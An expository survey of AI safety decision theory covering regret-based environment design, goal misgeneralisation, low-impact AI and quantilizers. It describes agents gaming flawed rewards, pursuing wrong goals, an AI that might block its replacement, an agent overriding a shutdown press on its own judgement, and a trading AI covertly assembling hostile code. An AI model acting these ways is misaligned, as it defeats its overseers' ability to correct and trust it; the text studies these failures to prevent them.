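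Their simplest version, whose regret grows as T^(2/3), combines optimism about which hypothesis is true with pessimism about what can happen under it. The agent begins with a very small set of outcomes it considers possible, so arms appear to guarantee high rewards. It plays the arm with the highest apparent guarantee for a block of rounds and enlarges the set if the average outcome falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the set's volume by at least a constant factor, so few are needed. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T.

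Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as having the outcomes form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, or having the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy for such an agent, but learning is still hard.

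*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without rewards. The learner may predict several labels at once, and is right if one of them is correct and the true hypothesis allows them all. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is roughly constant, grows as √N, or grows as N, in which case the learner may never improve.

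Appel and Kosoy show which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow more slowly than some power of T below 1, provided the agent can estimate outcomes well enough. For some classes, their upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and their lower bound as √T, so these bounds don't settle the exact rate. None of these results identifies a class of hypotheses that is small enough for an agent to use and detailed enough to explain most of the good luck it will have in the real world.

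## Generated training environments: unsolvable mazes and regret

Robust planners and infra-Bayesian agents consider possible worlds while deciding what to do. Designers can also apply an average-case or worst-case rule earlier, when they choose the situations an agent trains in. A reinforcement-learning agent starts by acting almost at random and gradually does more of whatever earns reward, so its final policy depends on those situations. In unsupervised environment design, a second program generates the training situations. If it follows a worst-case rule, it tends to build tasks that no agent could do, and much of the research since 2020 has used regret to avoid this.

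### Three ways to build a maze

The designer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each way of filling in these features is called a level, and the levels are the scenarios. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, compared three generators:

- Domain randomisation fills in the features at random, whatever the agent has learned so far. Training on these levels raises the agent's average reward.
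- A minimax adversary looks for the level on which the agent currently earns least, which corresponds to maximin.
- PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) looks for the level on which the agent's regret is largest, which corresponds to minimax regret.

Dennis and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, almost any sensible decision rule for ranking policies corresponds to a level generator. The rule gives the same ranking as the policies' average reward on the generator's levels, which may depend on the policy. The main requirement is that the rule never ranks one policy above another when the first policy's best result is below the second's worst.

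Suppose an agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and nothing if it never does. Partway through training, three mazes might look like this:

| Maze | Agent's reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost empty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding but solvable | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary chooses the walled-in goal. Every action there earns zero reward, so the agent learns nothing. The regret generator chooses the winding maze, where the agent can improve most. A random generator could produce any of the three, but randomly scattered blocks seldom form a winding maze.

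Unsolvable mazes are a problem for maximin itself as well as for training. If the scenario set contains one and rewards are never negative, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so an agent that solves every solvable maze scores no higher than one that never moves. Unsolvable mazes don't affect minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret on them.

Dennis and colleagues turn this into a theorem about tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose the lowest reward for success exceeds the highest reward for failure by a gap larger than the spread of rewards within either group. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then minimax regret selects a policy that does so too. The first policy's regret is smaller than the gap on every level, since it can lose at most the spread within a group. A policy that fails on a solvable level has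 a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't minimise the largest regret.

Neither maximin nor the average-case rule has this property. Suppose one policy earns 0 on both of two levels, while another earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. In another example, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, where 75 counts as success. Five other policies each fail on a different level, scoring 0, and earn 100 on the remaining four. Whatever probabilities the levels have, at least one of these five policies averages 80 or more, so the average-case rule prefers a policy that fails on one level to the policy that succeeds on all five.

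### PAIRED's second agent

Calculating regret requires the best possible reward on a level, which the designer usually doesn't know. PAIRED estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the agent the designer cares about, the protagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
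4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the goal is walled in, both agents earn zero and so does the generator. The generator does best with a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

The generator also gets a higher reward for easy levels that only the antagonist solves than for hard ones. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal after M of T permitted steps earned 1 − 0.9 · M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, if the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.91 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps and 0.28 for one that it solves in 200. The generator therefore begins with tasks just beyond the protagonist's ability and moves to harder ones as the protagonist improves.

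The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If neither agent can solve a difficult but possible maze, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and the antagonist could not do better even by changing their strategies together. Without this coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium.

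### Results on new mazes

The experiments used a grid with 169 free squares. The generator placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks, and the agent could see only a small area around itself. After training, five agents from each method made ten attempts at mazes that none of them had seen before. The success rates on the two hardest ones were:

| Training levels | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
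| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest reward | 10% | 0% |
| Highest regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED's advantage is clear, but its agents still failed most of the time, and an 18 per cent success rate is only nine successes in 50 attempts. Agents trained with the worst-case generator solved the Labyrinth more often than those trained on random levels, but did worse than the others in a simpler test with 50 scattered blocks. The paths they solved during training stayed about as short as those solved by agents on random levels, while PAIRED's agents solved longer and longer ones.

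Dennis and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated hopping robot. The generator applied forces to the robot's joints, and over 300 rounds of training its strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own to equal it. Once the worst-case generator reached full strength, it made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task feasible, and the robots trained with it performed better when mass and friction changed.

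Giving impossible mazes no regret has a drawback at the start of training, because the generator learns only from regret. If nearly all its first mazes are impossible, it can't learn to make better ones. In another version of the experiment, the generator went through all 169 squares and decided what to put in each. Agents trained in that version solved paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the usual version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the generator's early, random choices produced too many impossible mazes.

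Several later methods select levels without training a generator. Prioritised level replay (PLR) samples random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, so it can produce variations that random sampling would rarely find. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that changes to PAIRED, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, made it perform about as well as these methods.

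### Regret that no policy can remove

Regret can also lead training to levels where the agent has nothing left to learn. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left turn and a right turn. The goal is at one end, but the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The best policy for each version of the maze earns 1, while an agent that guesses earns 0 on average. Guessing therefore has a regret of 1 in both versions, and no policy can have lower regret in both.

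Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret is at most 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes after the agent has learned everything it can from them, just as a generator under maximin keeps choosing unsolvable mazes. An agent that guesses in T-mazes and stands still in ordinary mazes satisfies minimax regret, although it could easily do better in the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

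In another experiment, an agent pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. It earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The generator can show or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplies the reward or penalty by 10. An agent that has to guess earns about −9.7 on average, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, even an agent that always pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2. PLR trained its agent almost entirely with the answer hidden, and the agent then did little better than guessing when it could see the correct lever.

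Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to minimise regret in stages. The first stage finds an ordinary minimax-regret policy and fixes its behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the generator chose. The next stage removes those levels and minimises the largest regret on the rest, changing the policy only in situations where its behaviour is not yet fixed. Later stages repeat this process. Each stage keeps the original minimax-regret guarantee and never increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. The lexical version of Rawls's difference principle breaks ties in a similar way.

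Their algorithm for this, ReMiDi, learned to pull the visible lever every time. They also tested it on four simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk forward, and on others it had to guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. The average scores for walking without disturbances were:

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
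| Highest regret (PLR) | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to contain regret that no policy could remove, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The researchers say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations can occur on each level, which is often impractical. In theory it may need as many stages as there are levels, although the experiments used only a few.

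### Estimating regret

Another reason stagnation has seldom mattered is that practical methods don't measure regret accurately. One common estimate, Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), is

(1/T) · Σₜ [ R_max − V(oₜ) ],

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level and V(oₜ) is its own prediction of its future return at step t. If the agent has never solved a level, R_max is zero, so a very difficult level looks the same as an impossible one. Positive value loss, another common estimate, averages the amounts by which events turn out better than the agent predicted.

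Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked these estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, chosen so that the agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. A useful score should be highest for levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. MaxMC did not correlate with this pattern, but correlated slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent had already mastered. Positive value loss did a little better but was very noisy. Rutherford and colleagues think the estimates did poorly because the robot sees little of its surroundings and so predicts its returns badly. The fault was in the estimates, since regret worked well in settings where they could calculate it exactly.

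They propose scoring a level by its learnability,

p · (1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate. The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is how much it could still improve. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves 95 per cent of the time scores about 0.05, and an impossible level scores zero. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, typically tries the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. It did better than random levels, PLR and ACCEL in four environments.

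As part of the comparison, Rutherford and colleagues ran a worst-case test. They sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again to measure its average success. This is a form of conditional value at risk. Agents trained using learnability did well on this test, even though the method has no worst-case guarantee. A level that the agent always fails has zero learnability, even if a better agent would solve it easily.

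Researchers were still using both approaches in 2026. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tries to estimate regret more accurately because, if success and failure are clearly separated, an agent that reaches equilibrium in the true regret game can solve every solvable level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead, since calculating exact regret requires the optimal policy. *DiscoGen* (2026), a collection of machine-learning problems for programs that discover algorithms, includes environment design tasks and builds on the code for Sampling for Learnability. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the environments and the policies in a two-player game.

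### When an agent learns the wrong goal

Rare levels can also matter because they may be the only ones that show what the agent is trying to do. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to that corner will do almost as well as one that looks for cheese. If the cheese is later somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse will still navigate competently to the corner and ignore the cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

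In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the wrong goal loses more than C under the right goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and let total rewards lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. Training is never perfect, so suppose it may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal. If a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, that policy loses more than βC on average.

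Suppose 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, the corner policy loses 0.8 on each of them, and ε is 0.02. The policy's average loss in training is 0.008, which is below ε, so average-case training may produce it. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, its average loss there is 0.8. Its largest regret is also 0.8, so training that minimises the largest regret to within 0.02 can't produce it.

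The general proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore at most ε on average, however the mix of levels changes after training. If the generator finds only levels within δ of the largest regret, the bound becomes ε + δ. The agent may do worse if it can't see the whole level, because regret that no policy can remove may hide regret that training could reduce.

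This comparison uses the same ε for both rules, although keeping the largest regret to 0.02 is much harder than keeping the average regret to 0.02. If average-case training came within less than 0.008 of the best average, it would also reject the corner policy, but it would have to come even closer if the distinguishing levels were rarer.

### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the claim in three simulated mazes:

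| Environment | Common training level | Distinguishing level | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

In the last environment, Keys and Chests, the agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. An agent that learns to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need. The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. They compared training on random levels with two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL. Each regret-based method used either the exact best possible return or an estimate based on the highest return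 so far. In Keys and Chests, calculating the exact return required checking 21,600 possible collection orders for each level.

Agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. These agents still did well on the common levels and went to the corner or the dish on the others, so they had not failed to learn. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret methods worked when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of training. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, even 1 in 100,000.

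Longer training on random levels helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps on very few distinguishing levels still did worse than most regret-trained agents after 200 million steps. The result also depended on the agent's input, which encoded the dish six times and the cheese once. When the input encoded the dish only once, even agents trained on random levels were fairly reliable. The theorem about average-case training shows only that agents can learn the wrong goal, and their inputs can make this more or less likely.

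A worst-case generator failed completely. In most runs of Cheese in the Corner, about 80 per cent of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of random levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents trained with it did badly even on the common levels.

The regret methods also failed in some cases. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels when it estimated regret from past returns. Distinguishing levels in that environment have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by chance. Its highest return so far is therefore well below what is possible, and the estimate misses most of the regret. PLR and the main version of ACCEL also couldn't help when training contained no distinguishing levels, because they could only reuse or vary the levels they had sampled. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese succeeded even in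 that case.

Learnability may have a similar weakness, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested it for this purpose. A mouse that always goes to the corner never finds cheese placed elsewhere, so its success rate on those levels is zero, and so is their learnability. The generator would skip the levels that could correct the mouse, unless the mouse sometimes found the cheese by accident.

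The regret guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true in practice. If the reward function is wrong on a few unusual levels, an agent that behaves well there appears to have high regret. A generator that maximises regret would then select those levels, and training on them would teach the agent to pursue the incorrect reward.

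## Low-impact AI under uncertainty about the right utility function

A designer who suspects that a utility function is wrong can list several candidates and treat each one as a scenario. The worst-case rule appeals to people who want a powerful AI to do a limited job and otherwise leave the world alone. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of a spam-filtering AI that could achieve its goal by shutting down the internet. Designers could forbid this, but they would have to forbid more things as the AI became more powerful.

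### No worse than shutdown

One proposal for low-impact AI applies the worst-case rule to a set V of candidate utility functions. If X is the outcome, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

min over v in V of E[ v(X) | O; π ],

where every function is adjusted so that E[ v(X) | O; shutdown ] = 0. O is a body of observations about our world that the designers build into the AI. Shutting down scores zero on every function, so the best policy has a minimum of at least zero. If the correct function is in the set, the AI can't be expected to make things worse than shutdown would, even though nobody knows which function is correct.

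Suppose an AI manages a farm, and its designers aren't sure whether they should care about the harvest or the river.

| Policy | Harvest | River | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drain the marsh | 60 | −10 | 25 | −10 |
| Mend the pumps | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |

With equal weights, the average-case agent drains the marsh. The worst-case agent mends the pumps.

The observations O are there to prevent the AI from offsetting a utility function's losses in one possible world with its gains in another. An AI that thinks it could be in either of two equally likely worlds could adopt a policy of gaining 60 on Harvest and losing 10 on River in one world, and doing the reverse in the other. Each function then has an expected score of 25, so the policy looks excellent, but the people in the first world still lose their river. To rule this out, the designers would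 have to give the AI everything they know about their own world, and nobody can write all of that down. An AI that had the information but reasoned badly about it might make the same mistake.

The zero point is also hard to calculate because the expected value of shutdown depends on what people would do without this AI, including whether they would later build a better one.

### Why the zero point matters

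Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change its ranking of outcomes. But the worst-case rule compares scores from different functions, so both changes can affect the agent's choice. If the designers recorded River on a scale from −1,000 to −900, it would always give the lowest score, and Harvest would never affect the choice. Shifting every function so that shutdown scores zero removes this offset.

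Setting the utility of shutdown to zero doesn't fix the scale of each utility function. Multiplying the River utility function by 10 can't turn a loss into a gain, so the same policies remain at least as good as shutdown, and the safety guarantee depends only on the zero point. But rescaling can change which of those policies the agent prefers, so the useful work it does depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

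A commenter on the proposal worried that one low-scoring function would crowd out the others. The reply was that the common zero point mostly prevents this, but that the agent will still put more effort into a function that is hard to raise. If a day's work raises Harvest by 10 points or River by 1, a worst-case agent with ten days will work on River for about nine of them, so that both functions reach about 9.1. An average-case agent would work only on Harvest and raise it to 100. The commenter suggested a rule that is close to the average when the agent has few resources and approaches the minimum as it gains more. A soft minimum with k = 0.1 does this. Under it, the agent works on Harvest for about 3 days if it has 10, but for only about 11 if it has 100.

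The same commenter asked what happens if the set includes a mistaken utility function. The AI might predict that people will notice the mistake and build a replacement AI without that function, and so have a reason to stop them. But people would also build the replacement after a shutdown, so the zero point already includes its benefits. Blocking the replacement would push the correct function below zero, which the worst-case rule forbids if that function is in the set. If the function people later settle on isn't in the set, the rule doesn't protect it.

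### Paralysis from opposed functions

A longer list of functions is more likely to include the correct one, but it is also more likely to leave the AI with nothing it can do. Suppose V contains both v and −v, for instance because two people want opposite sides to win an election. For any policy π, let e be the expected value of v. The expected value of −v is then −e, so

min over V of the expected scores ≤ min(e, −e) = −|e| ≤ 0.

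Shutdown is optimal because its minimum is zero and no policy has a higher minimum. Another policy can tie with shutdown only if it leaves the expected value of v unchanged and doesn't lower the expected value of any other function in the set.

Paralysis can occur even when the functions aren't exact opposites. If three heirs each want a larger share of a fixed inheritance, any change in the expected division leaves at least one of them with less. In general, a worst-case agent is paralysed whenever some weighted average of the functions is highest at shutdown, because a minimum can't be greater than a weighted average. The converse is also true if V is finite and the agent can randomise among finitely many policies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if no policy has a worst-case score above zero, some set of weights makes shutdown optimal for an average-case agent too. For v and −v, those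 weights are one half each. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.2·v, so the average-case agent chooses the same policies as if it were maximising v alone.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a set of utility functions in a way that avoids this kind of paralysis. Their agent maximises

u − μR,

where u is its task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the penalty's importance. In one version, R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the expected value of any function in a large set, given any selection from a large collection of facts. Opposed functions do no harm here, because v and −v always change by the same amount. The drawback is that improvements count as impact too. An AI that cured a disease would pay the same penalty as one that spread it, whereas the farm AI above is free to raise every function as far as it can. Armstrong and Levinstein also bound u, so that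 no success at the task is large enough to outweigh a very large penalty.

In "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences", Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the AI was never turned on as their baseline. The signal that turns on the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and they compare the world given that the signal arrives with the world given that it doesn't. This is ordinary conditioning, not an intervention, though they note that a counterfactual might be better for someone interested in the AI's causal effects. A complication is that people who saw the signal fail would probably try again.

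### Learning without a prior

An agent can sometimes learn which function is correct without assigning probabilities to the candidates. Suppose there are two functions, v₁ and v₂, and three outcomes:

| Outcome | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 |

Without further information, the worst-case agent chooses the compromise, x₃. Now suppose it first sees a signal that points to the correct function 75 per cent of the time, whether that is v₁ or v₂. Following the signal gives an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is correct. This is better than the 3 it gets from x₃, so the agent follows the signal, as it would for any reliability above 60 per cent.

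An average-case agent needs a prior here. If its prior puts 90 per cent on v₁, it chooses x₁ whatever the signal, which gives an average of 4.5 and a worst case of zero.

Learning conflicts with the need to give the AI as many observations as possible. The agent in the example benefits from the signal because it chooses its policy before seeing it. If the designers include the signal in O, the agent takes it as given and compares only the rows of the table. It then chooses the compromise and ignores a signal that is right three times out of four, because it has no probabilities for v₁ and v₂ that the signal could change. A rich O therefore protects people in the actual world but leaves the agent little to learn from, and the proposal doesn't resolve this conflict.

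### A small weight on the main goal

The proposal also has a version for an AI with a job to do. It adds a main goal u with a small weight ε, and the agent maximises

ε · E[u(X)] + min over v in V of E[v(X)].

The chosen policy must score at least as well as shutdown, which scores ε times its own value of u, so no function in V can fall by more than ε times what the agent gains on u. If u runs from 0 to 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the largest expected loss on any function is 10. Including u also lets the agent act when the functions in V are opposed, since it can accept a small loss on one of them in exchange for a large enough gain on u.

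If people are more likely to press a shutdown button when u is wrong, the best policy is to be more conservative after a press, but that may not mean stopping. Suppose the farm AI has drained part of the marsh, River is at −4, and someone presses the button. Stopping at once would leave River at −4, while refilling the marsh would bring it back to −1. The agent therefore starts refilling the marsh, because the baseline is shutdown at the start, not at the moment of the press. The repair might be harmless, but it relies on the system's judgement, which the people who pressed the button had just decided not to trust.

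### Scoring other agents' futures

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, apply both rules to a reinforcement-learning agent that shares its environment with others. When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra reward for how well others can expect to do from there. Let V(s) be a possible value function for the others, meaning their expected future return from s, with probability P(V), and let s₀ be the state in which the agent started. They compare three versions of the extra reward:

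- The average is Σ P(V) · V(s).
- The worst case is the lowest V(s) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
- The no-harm version is Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀)), so making others worse off than they were at the start costs the agent reward, but making them better off earns nothing.

A "caring coefficient" multiplies the extra reward. The value functions may belong to different agents or be different guesses about one agent. The worst-case version is easier to defend when they belong to different agents, because one of them really is the worst off. Another version by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues averages over the guesses about each agent and then takes the minimum across agents, as in Rawls's treatment of the worst-off.

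They illustrate the three rules with agents who enter a grid at different points and want to play with a doll. Under the average rule, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it leaves the doll where the longest walk for any other agent is as short as possible. Under the no-harm rule, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

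The measured results concern the average. In one experiment, two agents needed the same key to make a box, and each lost a point for every step. Their total rewards depended on the caring coefficient:

| Caring coefficient | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

Even a very small coefficient makes the first agent return the key, which loses it 1 point and saves the second agent 90. When the coefficient is above 1, the first agent waits for the second to finish, and the total is no better than before. In an earlier experiment, where the agents took turns, a high coefficient led the first agent to fetch materials that the second could have fetched just as easily. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they saw the same trend with their other formulas, but the doll example is the main evidence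 for how the worst-case version behaves.

Neither the average nor the worst-case version sets anyone's value to zero at a baseline, so an agent whose rewards run lower than everyone else's would always determine the minimum. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list different reward scales as a limitation. Another is that an agent might avoid finishing its task, because it is penalized for its effects on others only at the end. They prove that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward, future rewards aren't discounted and the agent has a way to guarantee that it finishes.

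### From unknown harm to quantilizers

The designs so far need a list of functions, which is likely to be too short to be safe or too long to be useful. Another approach describes the possible errors by how much harm they do in ordinary circumstances. The quantilizer, which the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), follows from this idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that maximises its winnings on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

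Let g(a) be the utility that designers can write down for action a, and let the true utility be g(a) − c(a), where c is an unknown cost that is never negative. The designers have a base distribution b that they trust, such as the distribution of actions people normally take, and they believe the expected cost under b is at most k. The scenario set contains every utility function g − c that fits these beliefs.

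If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), its expected cost is

Σ p(a)·c(a) = Σ [ p(a)/b(a) ] · b(a)·c(a) ≤ k · maxₐ p(a)/b(a).

The bound is exact, because all the cost could come from the action with the largest ratio. An action that people take one time in a million could have a cost of a million times k without raising the average above k. A maximiser that always chose that action would have an expected cost of a million times k.

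The remedy is to cap the ratio, so that p(a) ≤ b(a)/q for some q between 0 and 1, which limits the expected cost to at most k/q. To get the most utility within the cap, the agent should give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This makes the agent a q-quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by g. It imitates the base distribution at q = 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches zero.

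Suppose the utilities of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 1. The guaranteed utility is then 100 − 50q − 1/q:

| q | Expected g | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

The best q is about 0.14. It increases with k, and once k exceeds 50 even imitation has a negative guarantee, so the agent should do nothing. This is still a worst-case rule over utility functions, but it lets the agent act when k is small because the set leaves out functions under which ordinary behaviour would be very harmful, and −g is usually one of them.

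The simplest way to get the same protection is to draw N actions from the base distribution and take the best. The chance that a particular action is among the N is at most N·b(a), so the expected cost is at most N·k. If only one plan in a million is good, finding one takes about a million samples, which raises this bound to about a million times k.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the hidden part of the utility being a harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, covers cases where it can also be a benefit. If the hidden benefit is limited, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee. If the hidden harm is limited but the hidden benefit isn't, either maximising g or imitating the base distribution has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

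Great harm and great benefit can cancel out in the base distribution. For example, if half of ordinary actions have a hidden value of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden value of −1,000, imitation does no harm on average. But if the harmful half scores slightly higher on g, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Something like this could happen if small everyday choices have large consequences that people can't foresee but a very capable AI could.

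Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In the first, a car between two hills was supposed to reach the finish quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the designer wanted a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. People played each task to provide demonstrations, which ranged from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 runs with the robot.

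Agents trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and at pinball. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation on only one. Pinball was the only task that had a theoretical guarantee. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to exact quantilizers, while the tested agents were neural networks that learned from a limited sample of demonstrations.

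If g is so poorly chosen that only harmful actions score highly, no value of q gives a good result. One suggested alternative is to choose among all actions that score within a few per cent of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions when the base distribution contains very few good ones, but it gives up the cap, because people might almost never take the actions that remain.

### Many small decisions

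Quantilizing each decision separately gives much weaker protection than quantilizing a whole plan. For example, an agent might play two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and receiving that much utility, with a uniform base distribution and q = 1/8. If it quantilizes each game separately, it always picks two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, so if all the harm comes from those pairs, the expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution. If the agent quantilizes the pair as a whole, it samples from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and its expected harm is at most eight times that of the base distribution.

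If the harms from separate decisions simply add up, the agent can safely quantilize the decisions one at a time. This can be dangerous when the harm depends on the combination of decisions. For example, suppose a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes each equally likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. The AI could use its trades to write the code of a hostile AI. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

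This example is contrived, and separate quantilizers wouldn't normally coordinate their trades like this, but it shows that limiting each step doesn't limit the plan as a whole. To get the stronger guarantee, the agent needs to quantilize over whole plans, but good plans may be extremely rare among the plans people would produce by habit.

### Letting reliability set the limit

To use the formula, a designer needs to know k, which means knowing how much unrecognised harm ordinary behaviour does. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes setting the limit based on how well the AI's estimate of human values performs on familiar cases, which is easier to measure.

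The AI has a distribution φ over utility functions, learned for example from demonstrations that people have rated. Its loss on a policy is −log φ of that policy's true value, so the loss is small when φ considers the true value likely. Testing φ on new examples gives an upper limit B on the average loss under the base distribution. The loss can be negative, so Gillen adds a constant C that keeps the sum at or above zero. The argument about costs then gives

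average loss under p + C ≤ (B + C)/q,

where 1/q is now the largest ratio of p to the base distribution. Gillen defines G(p) as the set of all utility functions that satisfy this inequality, and the agent chooses the p with the highest value of

min over V in G(p) of the expected value of V under p.

The scenario set therefore depends on the policy. If the agent stays close to ordinary behaviour, the set contains only functions that agree fairly well with φ. As the agent moves further from ordinary behaviour, the set grows to include worse possibilities, which eventually lowers the guarantee.

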